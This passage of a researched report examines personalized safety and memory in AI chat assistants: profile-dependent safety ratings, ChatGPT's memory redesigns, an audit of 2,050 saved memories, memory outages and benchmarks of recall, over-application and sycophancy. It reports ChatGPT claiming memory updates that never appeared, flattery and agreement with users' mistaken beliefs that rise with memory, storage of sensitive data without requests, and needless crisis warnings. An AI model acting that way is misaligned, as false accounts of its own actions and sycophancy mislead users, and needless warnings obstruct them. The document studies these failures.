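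People might volunteer the important facts without being asked. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about health and money. Healthcare and finance professionals wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles, and another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

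The researchers then added up to five facts from the profile to the question. This raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from the judge that hadn't seen the profile. Scores did not differ significantly between adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant and adding those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. But the two lists were nearly the same, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions, so this result doesn't show that RAISE's ordering is pointless.

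The size of the gap is doubtful. The judge's instructions allowed it to deduct a point simply because a user was highly vulnerable, which could account for half of the original two-point drop and all of the one-point drop that remained after users disclosed more. No human experts checked the scores.

### Evidence from real conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected real ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan rather than inventing users. The histories contained 15,555 conversations about health, and for 5,657 of these, the user had revealed something relevant to their health in an earlier conversation. A language model scored these conversations twice, first in isolation and then with a profile built from what the user had said before.

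Once the judge had the user's profile, the share of conversations it rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. About one in four of the conversations that had looked acceptable became high-risk. In each country, only 6% to 10% of those that had looked high-risk turned out to be acceptable for that user.

Scores for fitness advice changed the most. In one Indian conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting for muscle tone, which scored 6 out of 7 in isolation. The score fell to 1 because the user had had surgery on the small intestine, and heavy lifting could have caused a severe hernia. A question about muscle tone doesn't seem risky the way one about chest pain does, so neither the user nor the assistant has much reason to think of an old operation.

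Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used the same scoring scheme as Kempermann and colleagues, including the optional one-point deduction. They also checked three component scores to which the deduction doesn't apply. With the profile, the judge rated harm as more likely and more severe, and the answers' safeguards as weaker, in all four countries. The deduction therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result. The scores are a model's ratings of risk, and nobody knows how many users came to harm. The one-in-four figure also doesn't apply to everyone, because people with a health history on record were already at higher risk than average.

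The high-risk rate, scored in isolation, rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but fell in two countries with GPT-5.2. Part of the rise may come from scoring each conversation by its worst message, which would give newer models more chances to get a low score if their conversations were longer. All of these models predate GPT-6.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tests personalized safety in models that interpret images as well as text. It covers health, finance, emergencies, caregiving and relationships.

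### Assuming, asking or refusing

An assistant asked for a fasting plan can assume the user is healthy and provide one, ask about eating disorders first, or refuse. Suppose that giving the plan to someone with an eating disorder has a loss of 100, refusing a healthy person has a loss of 5, and asking any user has a loss of 1 in time and annoyance. Suppose also that 30% of people with an eating disorder would hide it if asked. The table shows the expected loss of each choice for three hypothetical probabilities that the user has an eating disorder.

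| Probability of an eating disorder | Assume | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 1.15 | 4.98 |
| 5% | 5 | **2.5** | 4.75 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | **3.5** |

Asking is the best choice when the probability that the user has an eating disorder is between about 1.4% and 11.4%. If everyone answered truthfully, the upper limit would be 80%. Many people hide eating disorders, so asking is much less useful for the people at highest risk. A user who has already mentioned fainting after skipping meals should not get a fasting plan just because they answer "no" to one question.

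An assistant can also take a middle course and answer with a warning. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety filter that builds a profile from the current request and any chat history, then scores the request's risk from 0 to 100. Based on the score, the filter allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. With a new user, the filter has only the request, so it would probably give the healthy adult and the person with an eating disorder the same score.

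A line such as "don't try this if you have ever had an eating disorder" takes a healthy reader a few seconds to read and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. But it only works if the person at risk acts on it, and people stop reading warnings that appear too often. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although its experts thought none of the prompts called for one.

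Refusing also carries risks, especially where doctors are scarce. Someone who can't get a fasting plan from an assistant may find a harsher one on a forum. An assistant can refuse the dangerous part of a request and still help. In Common Sense Media's eating-disorder tests on a 13-year-old's account, ChatGPT declined to give a minimum calorie number, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the user to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. Those prompts made the problem obvious, though, so they were easier to handle than a bare request for a fasting plan.

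Before the August 2026 launch, almost all of ChatGPT's responses to teenagers included at least one question when the prompt called for a crisis resource, such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. One tester wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. Common Sense Media argues that the assistant should ask something like "Where is she?" The answer could determine whether to send an ambulance and where, so the benefit of asking far outweighs the annoyance. The question shouldn't delay the advice to call for help, which can go in the same message.

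Asking also creates a privacy risk that outlasts the conversation. A user who discloses an eating disorder to get safer advice has given the company a sensitive fact, which the assistant may store and use again. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest keeping user profiles on the user's device, letting them expire or leaving them under the user's control. Deleting the fact immediately would protect the user's privacy best, but the assistant would have to ask again before the next diet plan.

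## ChatGPT's memory

An assistant with memory can remember whether a user has an eating disorder, so it does not have to ask before every diet plan. It can also bring into later conversations something that was never true, is no longer true or was meant to stay private. ChatGPT, the most widely used chat assistant, got memory in April 2024, and OpenAI has rebuilt the feature twice since.

### From a list of notes to a written profile

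ChatGPT's memory is a user model made of text. The software gives the language model some remembered text about the user, and the language model takes it into account when it writes an answer. OpenAI does not retrain the language model for each person.

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first stored "saved memories", notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The notes also tended to become outdated.

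In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reads the user's past chats and picks out what might be useful later, so the user no longer has to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. At first it only supplemented the saved notes. The version released in June 2026 works without them and keeps revising a single profile. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes this profile as connected prose, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Paying users in the US got this version first. OpenAI planned to extend it to free users within weeks, after cutting the computing power needed to run it for them to about a fifth.

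Dreaming reads whole chats instead of relying on explicit requests, so it has far more evidence, but that evidence is more ambiguous. Someone who asks about divorce law may be getting divorced, helping a sister or writing a novel.

A single profile can at least bring related facts together. Thurrott (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that saved memories could contradict one another, as in "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle." Both can be true of the same runner, but ChatGPT might use only the first and write a training plan for someone who should be resting. A profile entry such as "training for a marathon, currently injured" would be safer than either note alone, as long as the software removed the injury once the ankle had healed.

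### The trip to Singapore

OpenAI illustrates staleness with a user who once told ChatGPT that they were in Singapore and needed somewhere to eat. Back home in California, the user asks for takeaway that is still open tonight. With the stale memory, ChatGPT replies that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and lists all-night restaurants there. At that time, it was Saturday afternoon in California. With the new memory, ChatGPT suggests places near the user's home.

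ChatGPT corrects outdated memories by rewriting them as time passes. "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" when the trip ends. But if the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the update would replace an outdated statement with a false one. "You planned a trip to Singapore for July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went.

A trip is one of the easier facts to keep current because it has an end date. A statement like "I'm vegetarian" has no end date, so the software has to detect a change from later chats, which can be misleading. For example, a request for a steak recipe might mean that the user eats meat again or that a guest does.

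The takeaway error was easy to notice because every restaurant was on the wrong continent. OpenAI's other Singapore example is harder to judge. A user asks for help planning a few free days there after a work trip. ChatGPT has learned from earlier travel planning that the user likes wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners. Without memory, it proposes the usual sights, but with memory it builds a day around the wildlife parks and moves the hawker centres, which are open-air food halls, down the list because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating".

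That may be good advice, but it applies a preference formed elsewhere to a place where the user might gladly make an exception. Because ChatGPT gave its reason, a user who wanted to try the food halls could object. If it had left them out without explanation, a first-time visitor might not have known what was missing.

### Three goals and how OpenAI scores them

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by three goals. ChatGPT should carry forward useful context, so that a photographer doesn't have to list their equipment again. It should follow preferences and constraints, such as "I'm vegetarian" or "don't bring up Stan again". And it should stay current as time passes.

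According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's success rate for recalling facts on OpenAI's own tests rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The newest version still failed about a quarter of the prompts in which the passage of time mattered, and a slightly larger share of those that depended on a preference.

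An average like this treats all preferences alike, even though forgetting a nut allergy could put someone in hospital and forgetting that they like quiet restaurants only spoils an evening. By the reasoning in Elkan's paper, a safety test would weight each failure by the harm it could do, and a version with a higher average could score worse on that test.

The recall test also can't detect over-application. OpenAI builds it from prompts that require a remembered fact and rewards the model for using that fact correctly, so a model that brought up the user's camera in every conversation could do well on it. The next section describes tests for over-application.

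### What 2,050 saved memories contained

Outsiders rarely see what an assistant has stored about people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relied on the right of access in EU law to analyse the records of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their own data from OpenAI and donated it to research. Each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the US, and almost three-quarters were men.

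The exported files contain a marker for each time ChatGPT updated a saved memory. The researchers searched for these markers and traced each one to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 users. All are notes of the older type, so the results do not cover the profile that OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

ChatGPT created 96% of the memory entries without a request from the user. To detect requests, the researchers searched the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "store", "save" and "add to memory", and found only 84 messages that contained one.

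Word matching would count "How can I save money?" as a request but miss "keep in mind that I can't eat gluten." The terms the paper lists are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages. Unless the full list included translations, the search would have missed a request from an Italian user who typed "ricorda" ("remember"). The main finding would hold even if the search missed three requests for every one it found, because ChatGPT would still have initiated 84% of the entries.

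When ChatGPT saves a memory on its own initiative, it isn't necessarily acting against the user's wishes. Someone who tells an assistant "I'm vegetarian" may well expect it to remember. The transcripts can't show how many users expected this, or how many would have refused if ChatGPT had asked.

### Personal and psychological information

Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the entries and the GDPR's definitions of personal data. The model marked 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. More than a third of the users had saved memories that included something about their health.

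These labels are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time on average. That is only slightly higher than the 72% match with the model that a program would have achieved by marking every entry as free of personal data.

The 28% is also probably too low under the GDPR, whose broad definition of personal data would cover any note attached to someone's account. The model seems to have counted only narrower categories, such as names and details of people's finances or social background. The figure is better read as the share of entries that would reveal something identifying or sensitive if a stranger found the list.

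The health entries appear to conflict with OpenAI's statement that it trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) concerned health. Even if all 84 detected user requests had been for these entries, about 60 would have had no detected request.

However, an assistant that strictly follows that policy and does not remember health information protects the user's privacy but will repeat mistakes such as recommending heavy lifting after intestinal surgery, as in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study. Asking "Shall I remember this for future health questions?" would serve both privacy and safety better than a fixed rule.

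GPT-4o also marked 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, though most of it was less intimate than that sounds. The researchers sorted mental states into seven categories. Of the psychological entries, 73% contained a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% contained emotions. The human labels agreed with the model's much more closely here, at 93%.

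Some entries were still intimate. One recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The entry about loneliness could be out of date within a week. Knowing that a user relies on its advice should make an assistant more careful, but the same information would also help anyone who wanted to exploit that person.

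### How much of it the users had said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what the user had said. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, so it doesn't show that 16% of the memories were invented. Much of the remaining 16% could be harmless rewording, such as "the user" in place of "I".

A high overlap doesn't make an entry true, either. Suppose a mother writes, "My daughter is allergic to nuts. What is the best snack for her?" and ChatGPT stores "The user is allergic to nuts". The entry is about the wrong person, even though five of its six words appear in her message, an overlap of 83%.

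The average overlap rose from 47% when the researchers used only the latest message for comparison to 63% with the user's side of the conversation and 84% with the full history, which included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. If ChatGPT once stored something false and later stored it again in similar words, the first error would make the second look well supported, which is another form of the double counting in the motorway merge example.

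A second test answers the question better. GPT-4o read each entry beside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it.

| Rating | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The last two rows total about 185 entries, or nearly three for each user who had any. Two researchers checked a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the judge model about 94% of the time. They also found that some low ratings were unfair. In one case, ChatGPT had stored a user's name, which the judge model rated unsupported because it had no access to a file the user had uploaded.

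Other entries did go too far. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess about music, but if a user asked for diets like a friend's, the same reasoning would produce a false record of what the user eats. Another user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting. ChatGPT stored that the person had become a creative director at a sustainable fashion brand, which wasn't in the request and presumably came from ChatGPT's own suggestion.

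The ratings compare the entries with transcripts, so they can't detect an entry that matches what the user said but is out of date or based on a joke. Showing users their own entries and asking which were wrong would have tested for these errors. Guo and colleagues did this with Instagram's lists of users' interests.

### A warning before the message is sent

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that would intervene before ChatGPT has anything to store. A smaller language model, trained or prompted with examples from five users, predicts what memory ChatGPT might create from a draft message. If the prediction contains something sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a more neutral wording, such as "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" instead of "I really need to quit smoking cannabis."

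The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new version revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for the trained model and 100% for the prompted one. The researchers judged that the answers remained as useful in 87% of cases for the trained model and 91% for the prompted one. However, a message can reveal less than the original and still give clues about the user, as a general question about quitting cannabis does.

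The larger problem is that the tool may remove a detail needed for a safe answer, such as the mention of an eating disorder in a request for a fasting plan. The researchers measured whether the answers were similar and useful, not whether they were safe for the person asking. Warning the user without removing the detail avoids this problem, because the user can decide whether to keep it.

A user can also describe a condition in full in a temporary ChatGPT chat, which does not create memories, and get an answer that takes the condition into account. OpenAI still receives the message, whereas a local rewording tool could keep the detail on the user's device.

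### What users can see and change

In the new version, users can open a memory summary in the settings. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again". They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. Users can switch back to the older list of separate notes where that option is available.

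The summary is easier to read than a hundred notes, but it is incomplete. OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. So a user whose summary doesn't mention her depression can't conclude that ChatGPT will ignore it. With the older list, a missing entry at least meant that no saved memory existed. Neither format shows assumptions that the model forms during a conversation and never writes down. A later section discusses these assumptions.

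A second control, called Sources, can appear below an answer. It lists some of the past chats, saved memories, files or emails used to personalize the answer, and the user can mark some of them as irrelevant. This is close to the incidental intelligibility that Yang and Newman recommended for thermostats, because users get the explanation when they have a reason to care about it. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor. ChatGPT may also use remembered details when it writes a web search query, so an outdated home town or diet can narrow the results before the user sees any answer.

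Deleting something is more complicated than correcting it, because the same fact can exist in several places.

| Action | Effect | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the fact less often | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Delete a chat | ChatGPT loses that source | Any separate saved memory made from the chat |
| Delete a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log at OpenAI for up to 30 days |
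| Turn off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and all saved memories |
| Choose "Delete and turn off memory" | ChatGPT deletes what the summary shows and stops using memory | Past chats |

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has coeliac disease, and a doctor later rules it out. She can type a correction, which is quick and probably enough. But if she wants the mistaken diagnosis gone, she has to delete the saved memory and every chat that mentions the disease, remove the test results she uploaded, and disconnect her email if it contains a letter from the clinic. If she misses one of these, ChatGPT could learn the old diagnosis again.

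Turning memory off also leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Someone who wants a fresh start must delete those chats too, much as an Instagram user who resets the feed has to unfollow the accounts that shaped it.

Even when memory is off, OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. That could help someone who mentioned suicidal thoughts in an earlier chat, but it means that turning memory off doesn't guarantee that new conversations won't use context from earlier ones. Users can keep old memories out of a single conversation by choosing "Unpersonalized" before they start a temporary chat.

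### Memories that vanished

The best-documented loss happened in November 2025, when OpenAI reported on its status page that it was investigating missing ChatGPT memories. It later announced a partial recovery for some users and warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps. It then found the cause, began a fix and eventually reported that all affected services had fully recovered. *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), by the outage tracker IsDown, dates the first notice to 6 November and classes the incident as minor.

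OpenAI's admission is strong evidence that memories went missing, but weaker evidence of how much users ultimately lost. OpenAI's notices don't include the number of users affected, and the statement that services have recovered doesn't establish that every missing entry was restored.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* covered similar complaints while OpenAI's status page did not mention a problem. One user said the whole list of memories went blank while ChatGPT was saving a recipe. TechRadar advised readers to copy their memories into a document. Users could not load that copy back in, so anyone who lost the list would have to ask ChatGPT to remember each item again.

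The danger of such a loss depends on what the memory was used for. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* gives "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish" as an example of what users ask ChatGPT to store. Someone who saved this a year ago may have stopped mentioning the allergy when asking for recipes. If the entry disappears, they see nothing wrong until a recipe includes prawns, and they could miss shellfish in an unfamiliar sauce. By contrast, a user who prefers short answers would notice at once if ChatGPT lost that preference.

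For this reason, a constraint that protects someone's health shouldn't depend on memory alone. ChatGPT's custom instructions, which the user writes and are separate from memory, are a better place to record an allergy, and repeating the allergy in the request is better still.

Other reports come from OpenAI's user forum and are much weaker evidence. In *Memory all deleted and wiped clean with 4o launch*, a user says their memory list was empty after OpenAI released GPT-4o, although old chats still carried the label "Memory updated". The user recovered the entries by searching the exported data for the marker that Dash and colleagues later used. Those details make the account credible, but it cannot establish the cause or how many others had the same problem.

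A poster in *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything* cleared more than 100 memories to reorganise them, after ChatGPT said it could restore them. ChatGPT then reported successful updates, but nothing appeared in the memory list. If the account is right, ChatGPT's statements about its own memory were unreliable. It is safer for users to check the settings page before they delete anything they want to keep.

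The largest claim, which also has the least support, comes from an open letter in *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users* (2025). The letter says that memory failed catastrophically on 5 February 2025 and that countless users lost "years of context". The saved memories feature was less than a year old then, so "years of context" must either refer partly to chats or be an exaggeration. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any such event.

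### Memories that were wrong or would not go away

In the forum post *CRITICAL PRIVACY BUG*, a user reports the opposite failure, saying that ChatGPT repeated a detailed profile in new chats after the user had deleted it. The profile included family details and physical appearance. The user reasonably expected the deleted information to be gone and blames a fault on OpenAI's servers. That is possible, but the behaviour also fits OpenAI's description of the normal system, in which deletions take time to spread and ChatGPT can draw on old chats that the user has kept.

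A remembered fact can also be correct and still spoil the result. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume. The image included a sign he hadn't asked for, which he traced to the new memory feature. He told ChatGPT to "ditch the sign" and got the picture he wanted. He complained that he had spent years learning to control exactly what goes into a model's input, and memory now added material he hadn't chosen.

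This error was harmless because he could see it and remove it with one sentence. ChatGPT's projects reduce the problem by letting users keep some conversations separate from the rest. But Tom's Guide notes that a memory may then seem lost when it belongs to a different project.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's assistant Claude started with a different design. In 2025, Willison quoted Shlok Khemani's analysis of how Claude's memory worked at the time. Claude began every conversation with no information about the user and searched past chats only when asked. It kept no summary or profile. Users therefore knew when Claude was using memory, and it recalled their own conversations instead of rewritten versions.

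That design would have spared Willison the unwanted sign, but it would not have protected a user who asked for a recipe and forgot to mention an allergy, because Claude would have had no reason to check for one. Later in 2025, Anthropic moved closer to ChatGPT's approach by introducing a memory summary that users could read and edit, with a separate memory for each project.

Google's Gemini also began learning from past chats in 2025. Google switched this on by default but let users turn it off, and added temporary chats that do not influence later answers. Users could also enter facts for Gemini to remember on a separate page, which kept those facts apart from what it learned from their chats.

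## Tests of how assistants use remembered preferences

An assistant that has correctly stored a fact about its user may still fail to act on it when it matters, or may apply it where it is irrelevant (over-application). Most tests measure only one of these failures, so an assistant that ignored its memory entirely could do well on a test for over-application.

### Recalling an allergy and acting on it

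*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The memory software stores the allergy correctly, but when the user asks for a Thai dish in a later conversation, the assistant suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

To find out how common such failures are, the researchers tested assistants on 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. The Know test uses a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test uses a task that the preference should affect but that doesn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. An assistant passes the Act test if GPT-5, acting as judge, finds that the assistant's answer takes more account of the preference than an answer its underlying model wrote without any memory.

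Each preference came in three versions. In the explicit version, the user says that she gets hay fever every spring. In the incidental version, she asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the inferential version, she talks about visiting temples during a spring festival, describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't make her sleepy.

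The researchers tested 16 systems. Four were language models that read the user's whole history, and 12 used software to search or condense it. Averaged over the three versions, the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, acted on 16% when it read the whole history. With Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations, the same model acted on 55%. The table, calculated from the published rates and counts, shows what happened to the 1,000 preferences with Mem0.

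| How the user revealed the preference | Recalled and acted on | Recalled but not acted on | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 704 | 273 | 23 |
| Mentioned in passing | 141 | 168 | 691 |
| Implied by behaviour | 242 | 281 | 477 |

Assistants had more trouble recalling preferences mentioned in passing than those the user only implied. Users imply a preference in conversations closely related to it, whereas an allergy mentioned in a work email is a side detail that an assistant can easily miss.

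Suppose 1,000 people each reveal a food allergy in an email they want polished, and the assistant treats allergies like the average preference. When they ask for a recipe, only 141 get an answer that takes the allergy into account. Another 168 get an answer that ignores it, but if they asked whether the assistant knew about the allergy, it would say yes, and they could reasonably conclude that its recipes were safe. The true figures for allergies are probably worse, because the assistants tested acted on health preferences less often than on any other kind. Preferences about therapy and emotions were the easiest to recall but the second least likely to affect the answer.

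Feng and colleagues then examined the 722 cases in which the Mem0 system passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the original conversation and reran the task. If the model passed, they classed the case as a retrieval failure, meaning that the software had not found the relevant conversation. If it failed, they gave it a one-line statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If it then passed, they classed the case as a comprehension failure, because the model had been unable to extract the preference from the conversation. If it still failed, they classed the case as an application failure.

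Comprehension accounted for 53.0% of the failures, retrieval for 30.7% and application for 16.2%. For preferences that the user had stated directly, retrieval was the largest cause, at 48.7%. One likely reason is that such software looks for memories that resemble the request, and "Thai dinner" doesn't closely resemble "peanut allergy". Placing either the conversation or the plain statement beside the request fixed about 84% of the failures, which supports the advice to repeat an allergy whenever it matters. But in 117 cases, the model ignored a plain statement beside the request. All of these figures come from GPT-4o-mini, and stronger models should make fewer comprehension errors.

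The Act test is also a rough measure of danger. Zep, another memory program, recalled only 2.3% of the preferences mentioned in passing but passed the Act test on 10.8% of them, so some passes must be luck. Some failures are also harmless. If the answer without memory happened to avoid peanuts, an equally safe answer with memory might not count as a pass because it was no better.

### Preferences that fade during a conversation

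A preference can also lose its effect within a single conversation. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced the PrefEval test in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*. In one example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, a question that an ordinary answer would meet with many jazz clubs. The test has 1,000 pairs of preferences and requests, with each preference expressed in three forms, from a direct statement to a hint in a longer exchange. The researchers placed unrelated conversation between the preference and the request.

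The models, most of them from 2024, followed about 80% of directly stated preferences at first, but fewer than 30% after five unrelated exchanges and almost none after 300. The test used no memory software, and the preference was still in the text the model received.

Adding one sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences often made a large difference. The table shows the share of restaurant preferences that three models followed.

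| Model | 10 exchanges | 10, with reminder | 300 exchanges | 300, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |

After ten exchanges, a one-sentence reminder was enough to make Gemini 1.5 Pro use the preference, so the model could evidently still retrieve it. After 300 exchanges, the reminder didn't help, probably because the model could no longer retrieve the preference at all.

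These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran PrefEval with four memory systems, and even GPT-4o-mini scored between 84% and 90%. The set-up may have differed from the original, but the scores suggest that storing preferences separately prevents much of the fading. It also means the model is given those preferences when they are irrelevant.

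### Drawn to irrelevant memories

PrefEval rewards an assistant for following a preference and never for ignoring one. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* introduced RPEval, which tests both. In its opening example, a user asks for audio to help them sleep. The software finds a stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, which is similar to the request in that both concern audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

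To build the test, the researchers used a language model to expand 20 everyday scenarios into 100 and to write short, natural requests for each. They then generated preferences for each request, some that the assistant should ignore, some that should support the answer and some that should dominate it. For a restaurant request, a love of hiking might belong in the first group, a fondness for Italian food in the second and a nut allergy in the third. Because the requests were written first, their wording didn't hint at which preferences mattered. The process produced 8,255 examples, and human annotators narrowed these to 953 for the final test.

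The researchers also classified the errors that users would notice.

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Filter bubble | Offers only things that match the preference when general suggestions would also suit |
| Redundant information | Gives both tailored and general suggestions when the user wanted one kind |
| Under-personalization | Ignores a preference that should have affected the answer |
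| Low feasibility | Makes an impractical suggestion, such as rousing music for sleep |
| Verbose generation | Repeats itself, for example by restating the user's preferences |

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, and under-personalization was rare. When a single preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time, while the four models tested did so between 6% and 38% of the time. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people correctly dismissed all of them in 75% of cases, while GPT-5 did so in none.

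The scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant memories. GPT-5 (12%) did worse than GPT-4.1 (28%) and DeepSeek-V3 (38%), but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst (6%).

They attribute the errors mainly to "attraction bias". A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and words already in the text become more likely to appear in its answer, even if they are irrelevant. This is how stray preferences turned a cat's present into a party in the example at the start of the report. A model that receives an irrelevant fact as text has to counteract this effect on every word it writes, whereas a person who remembers such a fact can leave it unsaid.

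*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions accompanied by memories from unrelated parts of a user's life. Half of the models failed on more than 53% of these questions, and failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. One common error was applying the user's traits to someone else.

The figures overstate how often this happens in everyday use. The researchers searched automatically for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. They also generated three answers to each question and counted a failure if any was bad. If a model's failures are spread evenly over the questions, a failure rate of 53% means that about 22% of single answers are bad. If the same questions fail every time, the share could be as high as 53%.

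### Remembering a belief and agreeing with it

Memory can also make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Suppose a user mentions that a teacher told them the Great Wall is visible from space. If the user asks a neutral question about it months later, the assistant may treat the stored remark as evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added mistaken memories like this to factual questions, and the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56% to 40%.

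A chatbot without memory can flatter a user who states an opinion, but the user knows that the opinion is in the conversation. If the chatbot has memory, the opinion can influence its answers long after the user has forgotten stating it. If an answer makes the user more confident and they repeat the opinion, the chatbot may store it again, much as a video feed learns from viewing that its own recommendations caused.

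Zhang and colleagues measured how memory affects sycophancy in six language models, using four memory systems, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. The users were ordinary people, not attackers, and the stored memories about them were truthful. Without memory, the models gave sycophantic answers to 19.3% of the questions on average. The researchers report averages between about 37.5% and 44.9% with memory, though the results in their table give slightly higher averages of 40% to 45%.

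The averages cover large differences between models. GPT-5.1 rose from 2.5% to about 8%, while Qwen-3-8B rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%. Even when the models knew nothing about the user, they agreed too readily on some of these questions, with a baseline rate of 19.3%.

The sycophancy questions come from PersistBench, where Pulipaka and colleagues found a median failure rate of about 97%. The two studies are therefore not independent confirmations, and their results differ widely even for the same model. Gemini 3 Pro failed every sycophancy question in the original study but only 36% to 44% in the later one. The original study counted the worst of three answers, which could raise a 44% failure rate to 82% at most. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how the judges scored the answers and from memory software that left out some of the beliefs.

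### Studies with separate evidence

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expresses a misconception to an assistant. They asked models exam-style questions with fixed answers, so they didn't need a judge to decide what counted as agreement. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the conversation history switched to the user's wrong answer with it.

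On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 1.1% of the time when it had the full conversation, and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time when it had only the memories extracted by one of three commercial systems. The increase was much larger on moral questions, from 5.7% to between 18% and 41%. This may be because the model treats moral views as matters of taste and wrong facts as errors, even though the researchers chose dilemmas on which most people agree.

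The experiment also points to a cause. In the original conversations, the assistant often corrected the user, but the memory software tended to record the user's claim and almost nothing of the assistant's reply. On the moral questions, Mem0 produced switches at nearly the same rate whether the assistant had supported the user in the earlier conversation (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism.

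Bensal and colleagues report that storing the assistant's replies along with the user's messages, or storing a summary instead of isolated snippets, substantially reduced sycophancy without harming recall. An assistant with memory may retain a user's mistake if the user never explicitly took it back.

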